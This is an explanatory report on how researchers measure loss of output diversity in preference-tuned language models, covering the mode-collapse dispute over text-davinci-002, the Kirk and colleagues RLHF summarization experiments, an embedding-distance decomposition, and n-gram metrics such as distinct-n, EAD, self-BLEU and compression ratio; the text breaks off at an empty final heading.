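# Measuring output diversity loss in preference-tuned language models

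## What diversity loss means and where the claim came from

Output diversity loss is a reduction in how much a language model's answers vary. Researchers and users report it most often in models trained on human judgements of which answer is better. By these accounts, such a model tends to give much the same answer when asked twenty times for a random number or a short poem, while its predecessor gave twenty different ones. The usual name for the effect is mode collapse, a term from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator with a similar fault. Reports of mode collapse use quite different measurements, and the size of the loss can depend on how investigators sample the answers, what they count as a difference, and which earlier model they use for comparison.

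### Diversity as a property of a distribution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and diversity is a property of that distribution. Nobody can list every possible short story with its probability, so researchers sample answers and estimate diversity from them.

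A request for a whole number from 0 to 100 is a simple example. Entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible answers, is a common measure of spread. If all 101 numbers are equally likely, entropy is about 6.7 bits. If one number has a probability of 70 percent and the other 100 are equally likely, it falls to about 2.9 bits. Someone who saw only the answers could still detect the difference, because two independent draws match about 1 percent of the time in the first case and about half the time in the second.

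Two settings control how answers are sampled from the model's next-token probabilities. Temperature flattens these probabilities when it is above 1 and sharpens them when it is below 1. At temperature 0, the sampler takes the most likely token at every step. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and the sampler draws from those. If p is 0.9, the sampler never draws the unlikely tokens outside that set, no matter how many answers one samples.

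### The training stages

A base model has learned only to predict text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. The team first trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 example prompts with written answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score for how much the contractors would like it. Finally, the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the SFT model to produce answers that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

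Pure score-chasing would exploit errors in the reward model, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty. Leaving aside an optional term for continued text prediction, the training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π_RL is the model in training and π_SFT is the model it started from. The second part is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The number β sets its strength.

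This objective has a known best solution, and the solution shows what RLHF can do to diversity. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives it as

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start, one of which scores 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the better answer ends up about 7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.02 it is about 22,000 times as likely. With no penalty at all, as *SuperHF* (2023) points out, the maximum puts all the probability on a single best sequence. Real training only approximates these optima, but the direction is clear: the KL penalty limits concentration, and by how much depends on β and on the spread of the scores. The penalty also refers to the SFT model in Ouyang and colleagues' method, so it gives no reason to recover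 variety that SFT had already removed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), it also generates no new answers during training, whereas PPO has to keep generating them. Both count as preference tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with a check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct or whether code passes its tests.

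### The post that spread the phrase

In November 2022, janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. A later reviewer credited the post mainly with popularizing the term "mode collapse" for language models. janus compared OpenAI's instruction-following model text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3, and attributed the differences to RLHF.

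At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply to "are bugs real?" every time, roughly that there is no one answer, while davinci's replies varied. text-davinci-002 often gave the next token a probability above 99 percent. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 concentrated on 97. When the request was worded differently, text-davinci-002's top number changed, and it usually held between 10 and 70 percent of the probability.

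Two further tests made it less likely that sampling settings explained the finding. janus raised the temperature to 1.4 and saw little change, then to 1.9, where the text soon became incoherent without first becoming varied. janus also altered the bug answer partway through and let the model continue. In most cases the model returned to almost the same ending, which janus called an attractor.

The collapse was far from universal. Some prompts gave varied continuations, and when janus framed the random-number request as a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution than davinci did. Collapse was most likely when the prompt was a question or an instruction.

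### How OpenAI had trained the model

Within two weeks janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which withdrew the attribution because several credible sources had told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had publicly hinted at this in January 2022, writing in a footnote to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that the models on its commercial service used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one in the paper.

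OpenAI then released an index of its models. The page has since gone offline, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the relevant entries. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same index in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* to reconstruct which models were derived from which.

| Model | Training | Part in the dispute |
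|---|---|---|
| davinci | Text prediction | janus's comparison model |
| code-davinci-002 | Text prediction on prose and source code | The actual base of the two models below |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT on human-written answers and on model answers that raters scored 7 out of 7 ("FeedME") | The model in which janus found mode collapse |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF with PPO | The RLHF model in the later reply |

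The best-known early example of "RLHF mode collapse" came from text-davinci-002, a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. Human preferences may still have played a part, because raters chose which model answers went into the FeedME data, and training only on top-scoring answers is a way of training on preferences. A commenter on the update reported that Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, had told them the answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had undergone RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied the narrow range of outputs that RLHF had produced in them. OpenAI never published enough to settle whether this happened.

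janus had also picked the wrong base model, as a footnote in the original post conceded. The mistake probably mattered less, since janus found that code-davinci-002 gave random-number predictions very similar to davinci's.

### The reply

In March 2023 other researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They ran random-number prompts on three models (the base model code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and compared the entropy of the next token. Their first version used davinci as the base model, but they switched to code-davinci-002 after readers objected. The spike on 97 was absent from text-davinci-003, the only one of the three trained with RLHF. Across two of janus's prompts and two new ones, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

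They also tried a story prompt from the original post, in which a lawyer represents Google's chatbot LaMDA. janus had found it striking that text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave. davinci did this too, with somebody leaving in six of ten completions. Three of the others became repetitive. However, the researchers had set the temperature to 0.3, which narrows any model's output. The result shows that the ending was not unique to the tuned model, but it doesn't establish how often davinci would produce it at temperature 1.

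Their explanation was the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point during RLHF and so limits the change in entropy. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. They warned that the mathematical bound behind this explanation might be too loose to matter. Ye and colleagues also describe text-davinci-003 as an improved version of text-davinci-002. If RLHF did start from text-davinci-002, the penalty would have pulled text-davinci-003 towards the answer 97, so some other part of the training must explain why it moved away. The researchers added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after they wrote the post, did show lower entropy in a model after RLHF.

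The sharpest objection in the comments concerned the metric. janus had passed on an anecdote about a model that OpenAI had accidentally over-trained against a reward for positive sentiment, after which every story ended in a wedding party. The commenter argued that such a model might look as unpredictable as any other when measured token by token, because a story that ends in a wedding can be worded in many ways. The commenter proposed measuring distances between embeddings, numerical vectors that represent a text's meaning. One of the researchers had already tried this and given up because the embeddings of similar completions were far apart. The commenter had also spent an evening writing Japanese waka verse with two of the models and, contrary to the reply, found that text-davinci-002 varied its themes and forms easily while text-davinci-003 produced nothing usable. That is one user's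 impression, but the reply's evidence came from a handful of prompts and mostly from a single token of each answer, so it could not rule the impression out.

### Why people measure it

One practical reason diversity matters is that a hard problem with a checkable answer can be solved by sampling many attempts and keeping one that works. A model that gives the correct answer 5 percent of the time has about a 99 percent chance of producing it at least once in 100 attempts. If training moves nearly all the probability to one wrong answer and leaves 0.01 percent on the correct one, that chance drops to about 1 percent. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short commentary without measurements of its own, adds that raising the temperature no longer helps in such cases.

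The harm is easier to see in creative work. If a novelist asks for ten possible openings, ten rewordings of the same idea are little more useful than one. The same commentary mentions models that steer unrhymed poems back towards rhyme.

The third concern is questions on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher uses a model to simulate a survey in which 60 of 100 people would say yes. If the model answers yes all 100 times, the simulated survey matches the majority view but leaves out the other 40 people. Preference data also contain this kind of disagreement. The contractors who labelled Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2022 announcement that the average labeller's preference may often be the wrong target.

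### The decisions in order

Anyone who measures diversity loss has to make five choices, and the dispute over text-davinci-002 turned on nearly all of them.

1. Which outputs to compare. Several answers to one prompt give per-input diversity, which is what the bug question tested. One answer to each of many prompts gives across-input diversity, and that is where a model with a wedding in every story would stand out.
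2. Which metric to apply. Next-token entropy, counts of distinct words and distances in meaning can rank the same models differently.
3. Which sampling settings to use. Temperature and top-p alter the spread of answers from any model, so the report of a result has to include both.
4. Which controls to add. A chat-style question and a Python session gave opposite results for the same model. Length matters as well, and so does quality: word salad at temperature 1.9 is highly varied and useless.
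5. Which baseline to compare against. A comparison of an RLHF model with its base model measures everything that happened in between, including SFT. To isolate the effect of RLHF, one needs the SFT model from which that RLHF run started.

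## Comparing outputs for one prompt and across prompts

A model's answers may look varied when compared for a single prompt but similar when compared across prompts, or the other way round. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) defined a score for each comparison and used both to test whether RLHF causes mode collapse.

### Two scores from one set of samples

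Suppose there are N prompts, x₁ to x_N, and the model writes K answers to each. Call the K answers to prompt i the set O_i, and let D be any metric that turns a set of texts into a single number. Then:

per-input diversity = (1/N) × [D(O₁) + D(O₂) + … + D(O_N)]

across-input diversity = D(first answer to x₁, first answer to x₂, …, first answer to x_N)

Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers (K) to each of 500 prompts (N). Each model they scored for per-input diversity therefore generated 8,000 answers, and the across-input score used only 500 of them.

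Per-input diversity shows whether a model repeats itself when given the same prompt again. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the best-known case, ChatGPT's apparent inability to produce more than a handful of jokes. Such a model would get a low per-input score if asked for a joke twenty times. Its across-input score could still be high, because its answers to requests for a joke, a recipe and tax advice would differ from one another even if it repeated each answer every time.

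Across-input diversity detects habits that carry over from one prompt to the next, such as the model's habit in janus's wedding anecdote. Sixteen stories about a shipwreck have a lot in common anyway, so a low per-input score for that prompt would be hard to interpret. One story each about a shipwreck, a trial and a lost dog should have little in common, so a wedding at the end of all three would stand out.

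Researchers still report per-input scores in much this form. For example, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports them for EAD, NLI diversity and the Vendi Score.

### The summarization experiment

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries for the reward model. They then used PPO to train the SFT model against that reward model, with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.05. To save computation, they froze the first 80 percent of the model's layers throughout.

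They also tested best-of-16, which involves no further training. The SFT model writes 16 summaries of a post, and only the one with the highest reward model score is kept. This was meant as a control. If best-of-16 lost as much diversity as RLHF, selecting for the reward model's scores would be enough to explain the loss. If it lost less, the reinforcement learning would be the more likely cause.

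To measure diversity, they sampled the SFT and RLHF models at temperature 1 and applied three metrics. They used EAD, averaged over sequences of one to five words, as a measure of syntactic variety; embedding distance, which they call Sent BERT, for semantic variety; and NLI diversity for logical variety.

Their RLHF model was trained from the same SFT model they compared it with, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. They did not score the base model, so the results cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed.

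### What changed after RLHF

Per-input diversity fell sharply on two of the three metrics. Kirk and colleagues published the LLaMA scores as charts without printed values, so these figures are approximate readings from the axes. From the SFT model to the RLHF model, per-input EAD dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.4, and embedding distance dropped from 0.4 or a little more to 0.3 or a little less.

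The across-input scores differed much less between models. The SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 models all scored roughly 0.74 to 0.78 on embedding distance and roughly 0.84 to 0.88 on EAD, with RLHF slightly below SFT on both. NLI diversity was about 0.90 for every model in both comparisons, and the team saw no meaningful difference.

They repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of base models from Meta, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. For these models they did print the numbers, averaged over three versions of the training data. The per-input loss was far larger than for LLaMA. At 6.7 billion parameters, EAD fell from 0.79 to 0.07 and embedding distance from 0.45 to 0.06, so the model wrote nearly the same summary of a post all 16 times. RLHF therefore removed quite different amounts of diversity from two base models of almost equal size, trained with much the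 same recipe.

LLaMA's lack of a meaningful NLI difference did not hold for OPT either. OPT's per-input NLI diversity fell at every model size, and at 6.7 billion parameters it went from 0.06 to −1.54. The OPT and LLaMA scores are plainly on different scales, so they aren't directly comparable.

With LLaMA, best-of-16 scored about as high as SFT, or higher, on across-input diversity measured by EAD and embedding distance. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model alone could not explain the across-input drop after RLHF. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because best-of-16 optimises for the reward much less strongly than PPO does. Best-of-n can move a model's output distribution by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n in KL divergence, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples, while the team's training chart shows the PPO run reaching roughly 15. The same reward model might well reduce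 across-input diversity under selection as strong as PPO's optimisation. The team also sampled the 16 candidates at temperature 0.7 instead of 1, which probably lowered best-of-16's diversity and makes its high score more impressive.

### Diversity against quality

The same study is the source of the often-stated trade-off that RLHF makes a model better at its task but less varied. Kirk and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each summary was better than a reference summary. RLHF beat SFT, and best-of-16 beat both. The order was the same for Reddit posts and news articles, a kind of text the models had not learned to summarize. All three did worse on the news articles, by similar amounts.

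On a second task, general instruction following, RLHF ranked first and best-of-16 second. RLHF's advantage over SFT held up best on the hardest test, a set of multi-step instructions.

The evidence on quality is weaker for news than for Reddit posts. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF summary above the reference 24 percent of the time and the SFT summary above it 8 percent of the time. Human labellers rated each above the reference 30 percent of the time. This disagreement may be chance in such a small sample, but it leaves open how much of the gain from RLHF on unfamiliar text human readers would notice.

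### A larger KL penalty did not help

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that larger penalties gave lower per-input diversity and generally worse summaries. They did not explain why, although in theory a larger β should preserve more of the SFT model's variety at some cost in reward. Since the exact optimum approaches the SFT model as β increases, the cause probably lies in what PPO did during training and not in the objective. The error bars on these charts show how much the score varies among prompts but not how much it would vary among repeated training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

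In the one setting where Kirk and colleagues varied the KL penalty, a stronger penalty did not preserve entropy. This counts against the explanation in the reply to janus, which assumed that the penalty does.

### The missing effect in instruction following

Kirk and colleagues also ran early diversity tests on the instruction-following models and saw no meaningful differences between them. They suspected the metrics were the problem, because researchers had designed them for texts about a sentence long, and answers to instructions are usually much longer. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers than SFT models, and most of the metrics change with length.

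The baseline is another possible reason. These models came from AlpacaFarm, a public project for studying preference tuning, whose SFT model was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. If those answers were already narrow, preference tuning would have had less variety to remove.

A follow-up suggests that preference tuning does cause some loss of diversity. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, also started from LLaMA 7B and the AlpacaFarm procedure, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. They compared SFT with PPO, DPO and two newer preference-tuning methods, KTO and ORPO. The methods had similar scores on an average of three diversity metrics. But embedding distance alone was lower than for SFT after every kind of preference tuning except ORPO, which includes the SFT objective in its own.

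So the absence of an effect may depend on the metric, and an average over several metrics can hide a drop in one of them. This comparison is less clean than the summarization experiment, though, because Janiak and colleagues trained the SFT model on instructions alone and the preference-tuned models on instructions plus safety data. The safety data may account for part of the difference. They also changed the NLI metric, so their NLI scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

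### Splitting across-input distance into two parts

An across-input score, which compares answers to different prompts, reflects both how much the answers depend on the prompt and how much they vary when the prompt stays the same. If preference tuning reduces the second kind of variation, the score can fall even though the answers depend on the prompt as much as before.

With embedding distance, we can exactly separate the diversity of outputs for one prompt from the diversity across prompts. The derivation is this report's own and is not in Kirk and colleagues' paper.

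Scale every embedding to length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two texts is the dot product of their vectors. Let m_i be the mean vector of all the answers the model might give to prompt i. Two independent answers to prompt i then have an expected similarity of m_i · m_i, or |m_i|². An answer to prompt i and an answer to a different prompt j have an expected similarity of m_i · m_j. This gives

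per-input distance = 1 − average of |m_i|²

across-input distance = 1 − average of m_i · m_j

where the second average runs over all pairs of different prompts. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

across-input − per-input = average of |m_i|² − average of m_i · m_j

Now |m_i − m_j|² equals |m_i|² + |m_j|² − 2 m_i · m_j. Averaged over all pairs, half of this is the right-hand side above, and so

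across-input distance = per-input distance + ½ × average of |m_i − m_j|²

The last term is the between-prompt part. It is zero when the model's average answer is the same for every prompt, and it grows as the average answers move apart.

The table applies this to an invented model that starts with a per-input distance of 0.30 and an across-input distance of 0.80.

| Case | Per-input | Across-input | Between prompts |
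|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answers to each prompt become more alike | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Answers to different prompts become more alike | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The model settles on one random answer per prompt | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The across-input distance falls from 0.80 to 0.60 in both the second and the third row. In the second row, the average answers to different prompts are as far apart as they were before tuning, and the whole drop comes from less variation among answers to the same prompt. In the third row, the prompt has less effect on the answers. An across-input drop therefore does not by itself show that a model ignores its prompt.

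The last row shows that the between-prompt part can rise without a model becoming more responsive to its prompts. Suppose a model randomly picks one of its former answers to each prompt and always repeats it. The between-prompt part rises from 0.50 to 0.80 because the random choice, which used to vary from sample to sample, now varies only from prompt to prompt.

Anyone who uses the formula on real samples should watch for two sources of bias:

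- Leave out the comparison of each answer with itself. Its distance is always zero, so including it lowers the score of a set of 16 by one sixteenth and the score of a set of 500 by only one five-hundredth. The difference between the two scores then comes out too large.
- Get the between-prompt part by subtraction. A mean vector calculated from 16 answers still contains sampling noise, and distances between such means are too large as a result. The excess in the between-prompt part is the per-input distance divided by 16, or about 0.03 when the per-input distance is 0.45.

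One can also compute the across-input score from all 16 answers to each prompt, comparing only answers to different prompts. This gives a less noisy estimate than using one answer per prompt, with the same expected value.

### What the split does to the claim of across-input collapse

Kirk and colleagues took the small across-input drop as evidence for the kind of mode collapse janus had described. They argued that an RLHF model tends towards one style of text whatever the prompt, so even changing the prompt does not produce truly diverse output. They believed they were the first to show rigorously that RLHF causes this.

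Their embedding distances suggest the opposite about the role of the prompt. The across-input distance fell much less than the per-input distance, so the difference between them, which is the between-prompt part, must have risen. The table below shows this increase for OPT. The per-input and across-input distances are theirs, and subtracting the first from the second gives the between-prompt values, which could be off by about 0.01 because of rounding.

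| OPT size | Per-input, SFT → RLHF | Across-input, SFT → RLHF | Between prompts, SFT → RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.23 → 0.48 |
| 350 million | 0.46 → 0.12 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.59 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.68 | 0.25 → 0.53 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 → 0.13 | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.29 → 0.57 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.28 → 0.67 |

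The between-prompt part roughly doubled at every model size. In the largest model, differences between prompts made up about 38 percent of the across-input distance after SFT and about 92 percent after RLHF. Someone who wanted a different summary from the RLHF model would have had little success without changing the post.

LLaMA fits the same pattern, as far as the charts show. Its per-input distance fell by around 0.1 or more and its across-input distance by less than 0.04, so its between-prompt part also rose.

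A weaker version of the claim holds, since at four of the five model sizes the RLHF summaries had somewhat more in common with one another than the SFT summaries did. With many prompts, the average of m_i · m_j is very close to the squared length of the mean vector of all the answers, which can be treated as the part that all answers share. The shared, between-prompt and per-input parts add up to 1, so any fall in the per-input part must be matched by an equal rise in the other two combined. In the smallest OPT model, the per-input distance fell by 0.35, while the between-prompt part grew by 0.25 and the shared part by 0.10. The shared part grew by 0.02 to 0.05 at the three middle sizes and did not grow at the largest.

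A common style may not be the reason RLHF outputs are more alike across inputs. At temperature 1, an SFT model sometimes writes a rambling or off-topic summary, and removing those would also make the remaining summaries more alike. In the OPT experiments, choosing the best of 64 candidates lowered the across-input distance to 0.71 or 0.72 without any reinforcement learning. At 6.7 billion parameters, the RLHF model's outputs varied more across inputs than those chosen by best-of-n selection.

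A shared style is also hard to detect in summarization. Each summary has to take its subject from the post, and embeddings depend strongly on subject matter, so summaries of 500 posts on different subjects will have well-separated embeddings even if they all have the same tone. Stock phrases should be easier to detect with EAD. In the OPT models, RLHF clearly lowered across-input EAD only at 125 million parameters, from 0.86 to 0.69. At the other four sizes, the difference was 0.01 or less.

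### EAD and NLI diversity do not split this way

The identity depends on embedding distance being an average of dot products, and it does not cover EAD or NLI diversity.

EAD counts the different word sequences in a whole pool of text rather than averaging over pairs of answers, and a pool of 500 summaries differs from a pool of 16 in size as well as in the number of prompts. For the largest OPT model, across-input EAD exceeds per-input EAD by 0.08 after SFT and by 0.80 after RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suggest that their SFT model had almost reached the highest possible EAD on a single prompt, which would leave hardly any room for a higher score across prompts. Because of this possible limit and the difference in pool size, it would be wrong to infer that the prompt accounts for ten times as much of the variety in wording after RLHF.

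NLI diversity also compares pairs, but its scores come from a classifier that detects contradiction and entailment, not from distances around a mean vector. The across-input score minus the per-input score therefore need not be a squared distance and can be negative. On the LLaMA charts it seems to be slightly negative, with per-input scores near 0.900 and across-input scores near 0.897. This is plausible because two summaries of the same post can contradict each other, while summaries of unrelated posts seldom share a claim to disagree about.

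## Counting distinct words and phrases

The simplest diversity metrics count how often the same words or phrases recur in a pool of answers, so they take little compute and are easy to check by hand. Kirk and colleagues used one of these metrics, EAD, on their summaries. The main difficulty is that longer texts repeat more words, and preference-tuned models tend to write longer answers.

### Distinct-n

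An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a pool of text, N, by the total number of n-grams, C:

distinct-n = N / C

The two answers "the cat sat down" and "the cat ran off" contain eight words, six of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.75. They contain six two-word sequences, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.83. A high score means little repetition.

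Li, Galley and colleagues introduced the score in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) because they wanted chatbots to stop answering "I don't know" whatever the user wrote. Psychologists had used the single-word version, called the type-token ratio, since the 1940s. The choice of n matters because ordinary prose rarely repeats long sequences. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports a distinct-4 of 0.989 for the autobiography *The Education of Henry Adams*, which leaves almost no room for a more varied text to score higher.

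Every extra word adds one to C, but adds to N only if it has not occurred before. According to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024), the number of different words grows as a power of the total, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent is 0.7, doubling the text lowers distinct-1 by about 19 percent, even though the writer's habits are the same.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found that distinct-1 fell sharply as sentences got longer, both in film subtitles and in sentences made of words drawn from a fixed artificial distribution. A model that learns to write longer answers will therefore look less diverse on this metric even if its choice of words stays the same.

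### The EAD correction

Liu and colleagues proposed a different denominator. Imagine drawing C words at random from a vocabulary of V words, all equally likely. One draw misses a given word with probability (V − 1)/V, and all C draws miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. Adding up each word's chance of appearing gives the average number of different words in the draws, and EAD divides N by that number:

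EAD = N / ( V [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

Suppose V is 10,000. A text of 1,000 words, 400 of them different, has a distinct-1 of 0.40. Random draws would give about 952 different words, so its EAD is about 0.42. A text of 5,000 words, 1,200 of them different, has a distinct-1 of 0.24. Random draws would give about 3,935 different words, so its EAD is about 0.30. The second text scores 40 percent lower than the first on distinct-1 but only a little over a quarter lower on EAD.

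The remaining gap could still be an effect of length, because one writer could have produced both texts if the number of distinct words grows as text length to the power 0.68.

The correction is incomplete because real words are far from equally likely. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, with an exponent that *The Randomness Floor* (2026) puts at about 1 for English, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. The table shows how both scores change with the amount of text when we draw words at random from such a language, with the vocabulary fixed at 10,000 words.

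| Words drawn | Different words | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 510 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 5,000 | about 1,750 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | about 4,310 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | about 8,560 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

EAD first falls and then rises. Once C is much larger than V, the denominator stays at about V while rare words keep appearing in the text.

Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed steady across text lengths on subtitles and Reddit posts. They scored sets of 2,000 sentences with V at 30,522, so C was probably of the same order as V, where the curve is flattest. On Twitter data, EAD declined for longer texts, and they advised checking how the score varies with length on one's own kind of text before using it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes EAD as length-independent.

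The correction barely changes the score for small pools. Sixteen 50-word summaries contain 800 words, and with V at 30,522 the denominator is 790, so per-input EAD is nearly the same as distinct-1. Liu and colleagues tested the formula only on single words, so the result for longer n-grams depends on how V is defined. If V is the number of possible two-word sequences, the denominator is almost equal to C. If V remains the number of words, a large pool can score above 1. Anyone who reports EAD for phrases should state which V they used.

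So EAD probably did little to remove any length effect from Kirk and colleagues' LLaMA result, in which the per-input score roughly halved. Still, length probably doesn't explain most of that drop, because at the growth rate in the example above, the RLHF summaries would have to be nearly nine times as long as the SFT summaries to halve the score.

If all 16 answers to a prompt are identical, distinct-n is at most 1/16, or about 0.06, because N is the same as for one answer and C is 16 times as large. The largest OPT model had a per-input EAD of 0.07 after RLHF.

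There is modest evidence that EAD agrees with human judgement better than distinct-1 does. Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate the diversity of ten dialogue systems, whose replies averaged 8 to 11 words. The correlation with the ratings was 0.70 for EAD and 0.67 for distinct-1 on one dataset, and 0.60 and 0.56 on the other. With ten systems, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The instructions also told raters that a new word is harder to add in a longer sentence, which nudged them towards correcting for length.

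### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a score from machine translation. It measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in one or more reference texts, combining the results for several values of n, usually 1 to 4. It also penalizes texts that are too short. *Texygen* (2018), which describes a platform for comparing text generators, turned BLEU into a diversity metric called self-BLEU. Each generated text is scored with all the others as its references, and self-BLEU is the average of these scores. A higher self-BLEU means that the texts share more phrases, so unlike distinct-n, it falls as diversity rises.

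Some researchers invert self-BLEU so that higher scores mean more diversity. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) reports 1 minus self-BLEU. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a self-BLEU of 89.15 for human text and 79.60 for synthetic text and concludes that the human text is more diverse, which makes sense only if the scale is inverted.

Self-BLEU scores from different papers are seldom comparable. One baseline model in the Texygen tests scored 0.916 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.408 with up to five. Scores also tend to rise with the number of texts, because each additional reference is another chance of a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the Texygen paper leaves this number unclear, and itself uses 1,000 sentences.

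The time needed to compute self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores also grows with the square of the number of texts. Shaib and colleagues estimated that these scores would take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions. For 16 answers to a prompt, the time is negligible.

### Compression ratio

Compression programs such as gzip shorten a file by replacing a string that has already occurred with a short pointer to the earlier copy. Shaib and colleagues used this as a test of repetition. They joined all of a model's outputs into one text, compressed it with gzip and calculated

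compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A ratio of 3 means that the text shrank to a third of its size, and a higher ratio means more repetition. (One sentence in the paper inverts the fraction, but the formula and all the results use this version.) Unlike distinct-n, the method needs no fixed phrase length.

The order of the answers can affect the result, because gzip finds repeats only within the last 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words. When comparing two models, it is best to join their answers in the same prompt order.

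### Which scores overlap, and how length drives them

Shaib and colleagues compared these and several related scores on summaries of 500 articles from each of two news datasets. Each of six instruction-tuned models wrote one summary per article, so the scores measure across-input diversity. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most of the other scores based on n-grams. A loss on both distinct-n and the compression ratio is therefore little more evidence than a loss on only one of them.

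They recommend always reporting the length of the texts with four scores: the compression ratio, the compression ratio for parts of speech, self-BLEU and self-repetition. To compute self-repetition for a summary, they count how many other summaries contain each of its four-word sequences, add up the counts and take a logarithm of the total.

Nearly every score correlated strongly with the total number of words, including the compression ratio (0.87) and the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4 (0.81). The correlation was only 0.24 for self-BLEU, but this is weak evidence that self-BLEU is robust to length. Seven of the nine sources of text had a self-BLEU of 0.003 or less on this dataset, so the correlation depends heavily on the two models that scored higher.

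Shaib and colleagues then cut all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest. The table gives the texts' compression ratios for the CNN/Daily Mail articles before and after the cut.

| Source | Average words | Full text | Cut to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 |
| Human summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.50 | 2.32 |
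| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.45 | 2.29 |
| FLAN-T5 | 64 | 2.45 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |

At full length, the journalists' articles look more repetitive than the summaries of five of the six models. When the texts are cut to equal length, the articles are less repetitive than the summaries of all six, though the difference from GPT-4 is tiny. Llama-2 is the only source whose ratio rises after the cut. Its ratio of 2.96 is so unusual that it may be a misprint.

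Two sets of texts can be compared without cutting them to the same length if their lengths already match, or if the shorter set scores as more repetitive, since shorter length lowers the repetition score. On the second dataset, FLAN-T5's summaries and the human ones both averaged 21 words, and the compression ratio was 2.67 for FLAN-T5's and 2.28 for the human ones.

### Comparing equal amounts of text

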